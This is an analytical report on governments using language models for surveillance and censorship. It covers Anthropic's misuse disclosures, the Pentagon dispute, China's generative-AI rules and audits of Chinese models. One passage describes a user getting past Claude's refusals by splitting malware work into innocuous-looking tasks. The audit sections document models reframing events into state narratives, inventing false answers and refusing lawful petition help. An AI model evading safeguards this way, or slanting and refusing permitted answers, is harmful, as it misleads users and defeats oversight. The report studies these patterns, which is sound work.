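Some agencies used Claude mainly to write software. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that supplied data to a shared case-management system called Arman. Its files on people held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and included a tab for "action". One unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The other, in Qom, used Claude to build a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected social media users' identities.

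In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a platform that the state intelligence service could use to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collected call records, text messages and voice calls, and could write a dossier on any phone number. According to Anthropic, the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes the dossiers. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records.

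Gunitsky argues that automating repression leaves a ruler dependent on engineers. These cases suggest that a state that once needed a team of programmers to build a national interception system may now need only one person with a subscription to a language model. The ruler still depends on that person and, until the system is built, on a foreign company that can close the account.

### What a developer's logs can and cannot show

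A developer's logs can show the instructions a user typed and the documents the model produced, which are much better evidence of political use than a purchase contract. They can also show how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic acknowledges that in one of the "stability maintenance" cases, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention.

The logs don't show how common such use is, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases it had identified, which it writes "aren't typical misuse". The cases also leave out agencies that run open-weight models on their own machines and users Anthropic failed to detect. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so its Chinese cases come from people who got around that restriction, while most of their colleagues presumably use Chinese models.

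Anthropic also usually can't trace what happens to a dossier once it leaves the chat window. A dossier on a cardinal might lead to pressure on him, or it might sit unread in an office that has to file one every day. In a case involving what was probably an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, Anthropic found the work at a pilot stage and saw no evidence that the later stages had reached real targets.

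Developers also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches abuse, and in the same report it accuses Chinese AI firms of trying to copy Claude, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The surveillance cases may still be accurate, but outsiders can't read the conversations to check them. The vendor case has some independent support, because journalists at Forbidden Stories described a leaked brochure in 2023 that advertised very similar capabilities.

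According to HRIC, OpenAI has also disclosed that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents and foreign political figures. Editing reports helps an operation much less than finding its targets does, but the disclosure makes it less likely that such use is limited to Anthropic's customers.

### Minority languages and China's Ethnic Unity Law

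Automated monitoring works only in languages the software can handle. China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires online platforms to delete and report posts that undermine "ethnic unity" and directs local governments to improve early warning of ethnic unrest. Platforms already had to police such content, but some of it is in languages with little commercial value to AI developers. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that the law requires more than AI can yet do.

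Lopez, an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, found that the models he tested would still write hate speech when asked in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. A model that fails to detect a hateful request in Kazakh may also miss hateful posts when screening, but if it can write hate speech in Kazakh, it can evidently process some of the language and may lack only safety training in it. A better test of its use to police would be to give it Kazakh posts that native speakers have already labelled, then count how many hateful posts it missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. Police could also have posts translated into Chinese first, though the translations would lose slang and allusions.

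The Chinese state's own research suggests that existing models are not good enough. *The party's AI*, published in December 2025 by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes a government-backed laboratory at Minzu University of China. Turkistan Times reports that the laboratory is developing language models for Korean, Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian to support public opinion analysis and online security. According to the laboratory's website, its purpose is to "maintain national stability and ethnic unity".

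Those four languages include Mongolian but not Kazakh. The models Lopez tested still wrote hate speech in Mongolian, which fits his view that the state's progress isn't reaching commercial products. But the police might not need to rely on commercial products if the laboratory supplied them directly.

Tibetan speakers already have a chatbot that follows the state's line. International Campaign for Tibet's *Deepzang* says the Deepzang app answers questions about the Tibetan national anthem or self-immolation protests by telling users to ask about "legally compliant content". The app can therefore recognise at least some forbidden subjects in Tibetan, though a list of banned words might be enough for that. Recognising hostility in a private joke would be much harder, and users complained that the app made translation errors.

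ASPI also documents AI in Chinese courts and prisons. Lopez and Ottinger quote its descriptions of a system that compiles evidence for prosecutors and can recommend sentences, and of AI-enabled surveillance that monitors prisoners' emotions, expressions and movements. The prison systems probably rely more on cameras than on language models. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain had integrated DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to help process data. These examples are good evidence of capability, but none shows a court or a city using a language model against a dissident.

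### Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

The US government and Anthropic fought publicly over who decides how an agency may use a model. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred customers from using Claude to run fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans en masse. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

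The department held that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating the uses (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) sets out both sides). A democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a government but not a software company. Anthropic considered both prohibited uses unsafe and argued that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. Its case is stronger if existing law permits surveillance that has stayed small only because there were too few analysts. Language models remove much of that shortage, so a clause allowing "any lawful use" could permit far more surveillance than it would have ten years ago.

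On 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to defence. On 6 March his department ordered its staff to remove the products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington, and the two courts reached different results under different laws.

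Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her conclusion that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic". She also noted that Hegseth had proposed compelling the company to supply its technology days before he labelled it a threat. The government conceded that no statute supported its ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026). Lin left the government free to choose its own AI vendor.

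The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, under a 2018 procurement law. That law covers anyone who could disrupt or manipulate a system, whereas the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an adversary. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority therefore wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from a partisan opinion site, reports her argument that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

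The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for the department. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, and it left Lin's decision in place. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

Lin's findings are evidence that a government punished an AI developer for criticising it, which is one way rulers could gain control of the industry. The punishment did not make Anthropic drop its two limits. The dispute was about what a contract would allow, so it is not evidence that the department used Claude to watch Americans.

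### What a supplier's refusal can prevent

A contractual limit works only if the customer accepts it and someone can detect a breach. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. That finding helped the company in court, but it also suggests that Anthropic might not know if an agency broke the terms. An agency can also buy from a competitor that accepts "any lawful use".

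Training a model to decline works best when the purpose is clear from the request. Claude declined to help the operator in the Syrian case with covert interrogation or with creating fake personas on a large scale. It also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware to spy on people inside the country. But the same user got further by splitting the project into small programming tasks that looked harmless, and the safeguards failed to block many of the two Iranian units' requests for surveillance software. A request to summarise news about a cardinal looks much the same whether it comes from a journalist or a security officer, and a model that refused all such requests would be of little use to the journalist.

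Closing an account stops the user from getting more help, at least until they open another, but it doesn't affect a finished product that runs elsewhere. The Malian platform runs language models on local machines, and Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant disrupted the design work but not the deployment. Bans may also push other agencies towards local models.

A refusal therefore has the most effect early, while an agency still needs a hosted model better than any it can download. Closing the Malian account before the platform was finished might have delayed the platform by months, or forced the intelligence service to hire programmers to do the work Claude was doing.

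## Laws that require political filtering, and how developers build it in

Anthropic chose its own limits on how customers may use Claude and went to court to defend them, but a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has much less choice. Chinese law bans whole categories of political content and holds the company responsible for what its model writes, and a national standard sets out how to train and test the model. Part of the resulting political tuning is in the model's weights, so people in other countries also get it when they download a Chinese model.

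### From the algorithm registry to the Interim Measures

China first regulated the software that decides what people see in their feeds. Rules that took effect on 1 March 2022 require companies to register recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means that opinions can spread or people can organise through it. The company has ten working days after launch to file details such as the type of algorithm and an assessment of its own risks. In the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence*, the German think tank MERICS traces the licensing system for language models to the portal for these filings. Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, identifies information control as a central goal of the 2022 rules and of the later ones on synthetic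 media and generative AI.

Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of 12 that includes democracy, freedom, patriotism and harmony. The list gives a developer little idea of what to block. The article also prohibits more specific kinds of output, including content that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability. These terms are still vague, so a developer who can't tell what counts as "harming the national image" has a reason to block more than the law requires.

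The bans predate chatbots. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compares an earlier draft of the technical standard with China's rules on online content and finds that the prohibitions generally match. The Interim Measures add a stricter responsibility than that of a social network, which polices posts that other people write. Article 9 treats a chatbot's provider as the producer of its content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, remove it, correct the model (for example by further training) and report the matter to the authorities.

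Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and join the algorithm registry. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes registration and review as steps that come before launch. This description is stricter than the 2022 text, which allows filing after launch.

The Interim Measures mostly rely on other laws for penalties. Where those laws have no relevant provision, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Since January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, when a network operator fails to stop banned content and the consequences are especially serious. A large developer could easily afford that, so suspension is probably the bigger threat.

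The Interim Measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A research institute can therefore run an unfiltered model internally, and a company can offer one to customers abroad. Developers who release the same model at home and abroad have less reason to make a second version without the political tuning.

### How the technical standard tests a model

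The current technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks that developers should keep out of training data and answers. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, a category that includes terrorism and pornography as well as subversion. The rest cover matters such as discrimination, privacy and trade secrets. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

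| Stage | Test |
|---|---|
| Choosing a data source | Reject the source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Filtering training data | At least 4,000 items checked by hand, 96% of them acceptable; at least 10% of the data checked by software, 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates |
| Checking answers | A bank of at least 2,000 questions; samples of at least 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software; at least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
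| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of at least 500; at least 300 tried; at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of at least 500; at least 300 tried; no more than 5% refused |

The 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass rate are in the main text, and the other figures are in an appendix marked "for reference". The whole standard is only recommended, as the "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, indicates. But its introduction presents it as support for filing, registration and testing, so a company that wants its chatbot registered has a strong reason to meet the figures.

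The 90 percent test allows many unacceptable answers on political topics. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 400 on the eight risks under core socialist values, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of those and still pass, as long as it made no other mistakes. The refusal test is stricter, since a model tested on the minimum of 300 questions may answer no more than 15 that it should refuse.

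In another respect, the 90 percent test is demanding, because it applies to the model's own output before any other software processes it. If a model discusses banned subjects freely, its developer has to change the model itself and can't pass just by adding a filter.

The developer also cannot train the model to refuse everything about Chinese politics, because the questions it should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The easiest way to make a model discuss these subjects without producing banned content is often to teach it the official account. By limiting hard refusals, the standard therefore probably encourages reframing. A user who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere. Reframing is a "soft" form of control, which *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) points out is harder to notice than outright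 removal.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. Developers assemble the question banks themselves, so they could choose easy questions. In a note to its translation of the standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

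### One question and six places to stop it

In July 2026 HRIC asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. That was when the army crushed the pro-democracy protests centred on Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands. The model avoided the question and suggested another topic. A developer can build in this kind of evasion in at least six places.

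**Selecting training data.** If more than 5 percent of the content sampled from an overseas Chinese-language news site is forbidden, the developer should reject the whole site, including its recipes and football reports. The developer then filters documents from the remaining sources. This is likely to remove Chinese accounts of the killings, though some English ones may get through. A model trained on those English accounts probably contains information about what happened, even if its answers in Chinese never include it.

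Developers fine-tune the model on approved answers. Staff write each question and the reply they want, which could be a refusal or the government's version of events. The Standardization Administration of China requires at least one reviewer other than the writer to approve every such safety example. After training on many of these examples, the model gives similar replies to questions worded in ways it has never seen.

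In **preference training**, the model writes several answers and a person or another model ranks them. One answer might describe soldiers firing on civilians, and another might offer to talk about something else. If answers like the second consistently rank higher, the model learns to change the subject. It can then do the same for questions it wasn't trained on, such as one about a different protest.

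The service can add **hidden instructions** to the conversation, such as telling the model to avoid sensitive political history. The model reads them together with the user's question. Developers can rewrite them in minutes, which is useful when a new scandal breaks and retraining would take too long.

A **keyword filter**, which is separate from the model, can look for "June 4" or "Tiananmen" in a question and return a stock reply without passing the question to the model. A user might get around the filter by asking about "the day before 5 June 1989", but repeated attempts are risky because the standard calls for providers to suspend users who keep entering banned content.

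A final program can scan the answer as it appears and replace it with an apology. This catches some questions that the keyword filter missed, because an informative answer usually has to name the event. The user may see a few sentences before they disappear.

HRIC's result doesn't show which of these stopped Kimi K3 from answering. The suggestion of a new topic could come from training, a hidden instruction, or a filter's stock reply. Running the model's weights on a separate computer, with no filters or added instructions, would help narrow down the cause. If the model still avoids the question, the cause is in the weights.

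| Compliance point | Remains in downloaded weights? | What a new operator could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data | Yes, as missing or slanted knowledge | Train on the missing documents, or let the model search for them |
| Fine-tuning on approved answers | Yes | Retrain on different answers |
| Preference training | Yes | Retrain with different rankings |
| Hidden instructions | No, unless the operator copies them | Write new ones |
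| Keyword filter | No | Leave it out |
| Deletion after generation | No | Leave it out |

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues, which found that the censorship-like behaviour of DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its answers (distillation). This suggests that training was at least partly responsible, because a filter on DeepSeek's servers isn't part of R1 or those smaller models. Ko is a Taiwanese legislator with an obvious interest in Chinese censorship, but the finding comes from other researchers.

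Refusals are probably easier to remove than gaps in knowledge. If a model's training data covered the 1989 Tiananmen killings but the model was later trained to change the subject, modest retraining may be enough to make it answer. If the data left the killings out, the model has no information to give and might invent an answer. Whoever retrains it also has to notice the gap before filling it.

The standard closes part of the loophole for models that run on a phone or laptop. The provider must include a security module that checks the model's answers against a keyword list, keeps logs and updates the list when the device goes online. This requirement applies to official services and does not stop someone abroad from running the weights without the module.

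### The July 2026 study of technical standards

*Authoritarian Innovation*, published in July 2026 by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, examines how political demands become engineering requirements. It covers Chinese policy documents and company announcements from 2013 to 2026. According to United Daily News's *研究：大陸將政治內容管控嵌入AI模型 全球資訊環境恐受衝擊* (2026), relaying a Radio France Internationale report, the study found such requirements at every stage from training data and annotation to application testing and content tracing. The study concludes that Chinese AI governance treats any departure from the Party's account of events as a "content security" risk.

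The text of the 2025 standard supports much of this. It lists subversion alongside privacy violations and calls for developers to test for both in the same way. But the study's conclusion about "any" departure goes further than the standard, under which models should answer all questions except those that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit banned content. The standard does not mention 4 June 1989, so developers have to infer from decades of censorship elsewhere that the subject is forbidden. The study relies on policy documents and company announcements, so it is better evidence of what the state asks for than of what models do.

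The study raises the concern that the filtering will spread abroad with the models. It cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, where seven of the ten most popular models in May 2026 were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, so these figures don't measure worldwide use. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that Chinese models are the basis for roughly 70 percent of derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work. Many of those derivatives may be used for tasks such as sorting invoices, where a refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown doesn't matter.

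Adaptation can also add restrictions, because open weights let a government replace Beijing's political tuning with its own. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* cites documented cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates in which local versions of Chinese models censored human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights.

### What the Chinese government gives as its reasons

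Officials present the rules as a safety measure. The standard's introduction says generative AI is useful but creates new cybersecurity risks. Some of its provisions would be uncontroversial in most countries, such as the one letting users opt out of having their conversations used for training. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, argues that American discussion of AI regulation overlooks how extensive China's system of assessment, filing and standards already is. That is fair, but the same system is also used for political censorship, and a company must meet both the safety and the censorship requirements to register.

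The Ministry of State Security, which runs China's civilian intelligence service, has given a more openly political reason. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* reports that the minister, Chen Yixin, published an article in *China Cyberspace Magazine* in September 2026. Chen calls security the "baseline requirement" for AI development and wants a stronger system for controlling its risks. The summary accompanying Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, lists among the ministry's concerns that AI networks could produce persuasive, varied and apparently human speech so cheaply that it threatens the Communist Party's leadership and its position in government.

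Many governments worry about millions of fake accounts arguing about politics. That worry could justify labelling AI-generated text or limiting automated accounts, but it is a poor reason for a chatbot to refuse to tell one person what happened in 1989, because a private answer doesn't create a false impression of public opinion. The refusal makes more sense if the aim is to control what people know. *Authoritarian Innovation* identifies a related worry, that models trained largely on English and Western text could bring foreign political values into China. On that view, a chatbot's ordinary answers can spread unwelcome ideas even if nobody uses it for that purpose.

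### Rules in Russia, India and the United States

A state can get political filtering without writing any rules for AI. Since March 2022, Russian law has made it a crime, with prison terms of up to 15 years, to spread what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces. This gives Russian companies a reason to stop their chatbots from discussing civilian deaths in Ukraine, even without a technical standard. Unlike Chinese developers, they have to work out for themselves what to block and how to test for it.

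India came closer to regulating political answers directly. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, accused Google of violating India's rules for online platforms. On 1 March the IT ministry issued an advisory that told platforms to keep their AI models from showing bias or threatening the integrity of elections, and to get the government's permission before releasing unreliable models. The ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after the industry protested. Lawyers doubted that the advisory was binding, but a company with a large business in India might well have complied to avoid the risk.

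Companies also restrict political speech without any government order. *That Violates My Policies* (2025), a Future of Free Speech report that compares legislation in six jurisdictions including China, India and the United States, cites the organisation's earlier finding that vague rules often led to undue restrictions. The organisation saw more openness in some models by April 2025. A model's refusal alone is therefore weak evidence that a state required it.

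On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must let an agency charge the vendor the cost of removing a model if the vendor breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem. The order allows exceptions for national security systems and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

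| Rule | Who must comply | Political content | Penalty | Private speech covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures (2023) | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Bans on subversion, harm to the national image and similar content | Correction orders, fines, suspension, possible prosecution | Yes, including what users type |
| Russia: law on "false information" (2022) | Anyone who spreads it | Statements about the armed forces | Fines or up to 15 years in prison | Yes |
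| India: advisory (2024) | Online platforms | Bias and threats to elections | Threat of prosecution; legal force disputed | Yes, on public platforms |
| United States: order on "woke AI" (2025) | Vendors selling language models to federal agencies | Deliberate partisan or ideological judgements | Loss of the contract and removal costs | Not directly |

The American order is much narrower than China's rules, and a company that objects to its terms can refuse the contract and keep selling to everyone else. But the order isn't neutral, since its example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it includes no example from the right. Officials decide what counts as a violation. If maintaining a separate federal model is too expensive, a developer might also adjust the version the public uses. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that a dispute over terms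 can have consequences for a vendor beyond the loss of one contract.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is considering a rule that would apply to private products. According to The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI*, the rule would use the ban on deceptive business practices to require companies to disclose any political or ideological bias they have programmed into an AI product. A company could comply by publishing its instructions to the model, which would help users, without changing any of the model's answers. The danger is in enforcement, because the agency would have to decide which answers are biased before it could punish a company for undisclosed bias.

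## Tests of what language models refuse, omit and reframe

Chinese law sets out which political answers developers must prevent, but finding out what their models actually write requires testing. Since 2023, researchers have put political questions to models from China, the United States, France and Russia and scored the replies. Chinese models usually refuse or slant more answers about Chinese politics than other models do. Measuring this difference is much easier than finding out how much of it comes from political tuning and how much from inherited bias.

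### How an audit works

Researchers who audit a model for censorship need more than a hunch that a censor would probably object to their questions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) takes 145 questions from three sources: events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Thirty of the questions are controls about less sensitive topics that people in China can look up on Baidu, a censored search engine. If a model refuses the controls as often as the rest, it is probably cautious or not very capable rather than censored.

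A model's output is partly random, so a question it refuses once may get an answer the next time. Pan and Xu therefore asked each question in 100 separate conversations. Researchers also compare answers across languages, since a model trained on censored Chinese text might answer more freely in English. If the model's weights are public, researchers can run it without the developer's filters and hidden instructions to see what censorship remains.

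Scoring is the hardest part. Suppose a user uploads the photograph of a man blocking a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989 and asks what it shows. The table scores four possible answers using categories from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. A model in their study gave an answer close to the second one.

| Answer | Refusal? | Gives the expected facts? | Advances the state's account? |
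|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." | Yes | No | No |
| "A military parade that conveys national pride." | No | No | Yes |
| "A row of tanks on a wide street." | No | No | No |
| "A man blocking tanks after the army crushed the 1989 protests." | No | Yes | No |

The first answer is a hard refusal and the second is reframing. The third is ambiguous because the model may be avoiding the subject or may not recognise the photograph. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't answer" would catch only the first. When Yang and colleagues tried such a search, it found 73 percent of refusals and 4.6 percent of reframed answers. Most recent audits therefore use another language model to score the answers, and the better audits check its scores against those of human readers.

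The form of a refusal can suggest its cause. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish error messages, stock replies repeated word for word, and refusals the model writes. They assume that separate filters produce the error messages and stock replies, and that the refusals the model writes result from its training.

### Refusals and false answers

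Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models, most of them from 2023. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The results on accuracy are less clear. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key parts of a correct answer. The rate was about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent.

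Some inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as a democracy activist. Other answers left out the main point. One answer about internet censorship said only that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. It seems unlikely that anyone trained a model to write that. The model may have invented the answer because censorship had removed Liu from its training text.

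### Why estimates for DeepSeek differ so much

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it gives a final answer. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied a locally run copy and collected 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. For 97.3 percent of these prompts, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a standard answer favourable to China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China's "sacred territory" since ancient times, and looked forward to reunification under the Communist Party.

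R1 refused in the other 2.7 percent. The example refusal that Naseh and colleagues print reads like a filter's stock reply, although no DeepSeek server was involved. A model can evidently learn stock replies in training, which weakens Noels and colleagues' assumption about where such replies come from.

Naseh and colleagues picked the prompts because R1 censored them, so its 100 percent censorship rate in English only reflects how they were selected. They also generated 2,880 new questions on the same 96 topics, which are a better test. On 86 of the topics, R1 censored more than 90 percent of the new questions. When the original prompts were translated, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

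A second audit makes R1 look far more open. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used DeepSeek's own service to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. Only 12 topics, or 1.9 percent, produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11 percent, R1's reasoning covered the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither problem occurred with 20 control topics.

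The two audits used different prompts and ways of running the model, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. An answer that recites Beijing's position on Taiwan mentions Taiwan, so it passes Qiu and colleagues' keyword test. Naseh and colleagues would count the same answer as censored. Censorship rates for DeepSeek therefore mean little without the scoring rule used to calculate them.

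Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have answered if it had followed its own reasoning. They gave the reasoning to V3, another DeepSeek model, and compared its reply with R1's answer. Words such as "government", "objective" and "transparency" appeared in many of V3's replies but were missing from R1's, which they interpret as suppression. But V3 may have copied some of this vocabulary from the reasoning logs, which are full of planning notes about being objective and covering every dimension of an issue. The 72 off-topic answers are better evidence of suppression, because R1 had addressed the subject in its reasoning but left it out of the answer.

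### Reframing in newer models

Yang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 images on politically sensitive themes, varied the type of question, and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English. Claude Opus 4.7 judged every answer, and GPT-5.5 judged them again as a check. Claude classified 10.9 percent of the answers as advancing the Chinese government's account and 4.1 percent as refusals.

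Their most striking result comes from four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Refused | Advanced the state's account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Across successive Qwen models, refusals fell by 4 percentage points while reframing rose by 28. Most of the new reframing must therefore have come on questions that the oldest model neither refused nor reframed. Yang and colleagues conclude that Qwen's censorship moved from refusal to reframing, but these figures show that reframing can't simply have replaced refusal.

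Newer models may reframe more because they recognise more of the pictures. A model that doesn't recognise a detention camp in Xinjiang can't reframe it. The typical answer also became about four times as long, which gave the judges more text to search for an official phrase. Developers may still have tuned the newer models to reframe more, but the trend alone doesn't establish that. The models also differ in size and design, and four versions are too few for a reliable statistical trend.

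Reframing is hard to identify, even for people. Three human experts labelled the same 200 answers, and on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.39 on whether an answer advanced the state's account, compared with 0.97 for refusals. Both AI judges found fewer than half of the reframed answers that the human majority had identified, so the true rates of reframing may be higher than the published ones.

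### Help with petitions and protests

People also ask chatbots to do things for them, such as drafting a petition. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, each in three versions set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. The versions differed only in the place names and the word for the government, so any difference in a model's response must be due to the setting.

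In one case, Moonshot's Kimi gave a user practical advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities instead, Kimi declined and directed the user to official channels. The averages follow the same pattern:

| Share of English requests refused | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

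The Chinese models also refused 60 percent of requests that involved bringing people together, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. The gap remained even when the activity supported the government, with rates of 54 and 24 percent. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors left up a lot of criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

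But the models are less tolerant of criticism than that research suggests. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Three of the four could distinguish such criticism from attempts to mobilise people. When asked to label it instead of helping with it, they correctly classified it as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers play it safe by making models refuse too much, which also deprives the state of what it could learn from tolerated criticism.

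When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the difference in refusal rates between China and the foreign democracy fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. But in 23 percent of their Chinese answers, the models avoided the request without openly refusing, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models look more permissive in Chinese than they were.

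A separate test gives reason for caution about broad comparisons of Chinese and American models. Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, with harmful nonpolitical requests. The amount by which the Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded the American models' was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. However, randomly relabelling the eight models as Chinese or American would produce a gap at least that large 24 percent of the time, and the gap disappears when GPT-4o and Gemini are excluded.

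### Benchmarks by interested parties

Some of the people and institutions that run these tests have a stake in the results. Ko, the Taiwanese legislator, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English and did most of the scoring himself. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoid a list of Communist Party phrases. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini got full marks in both.

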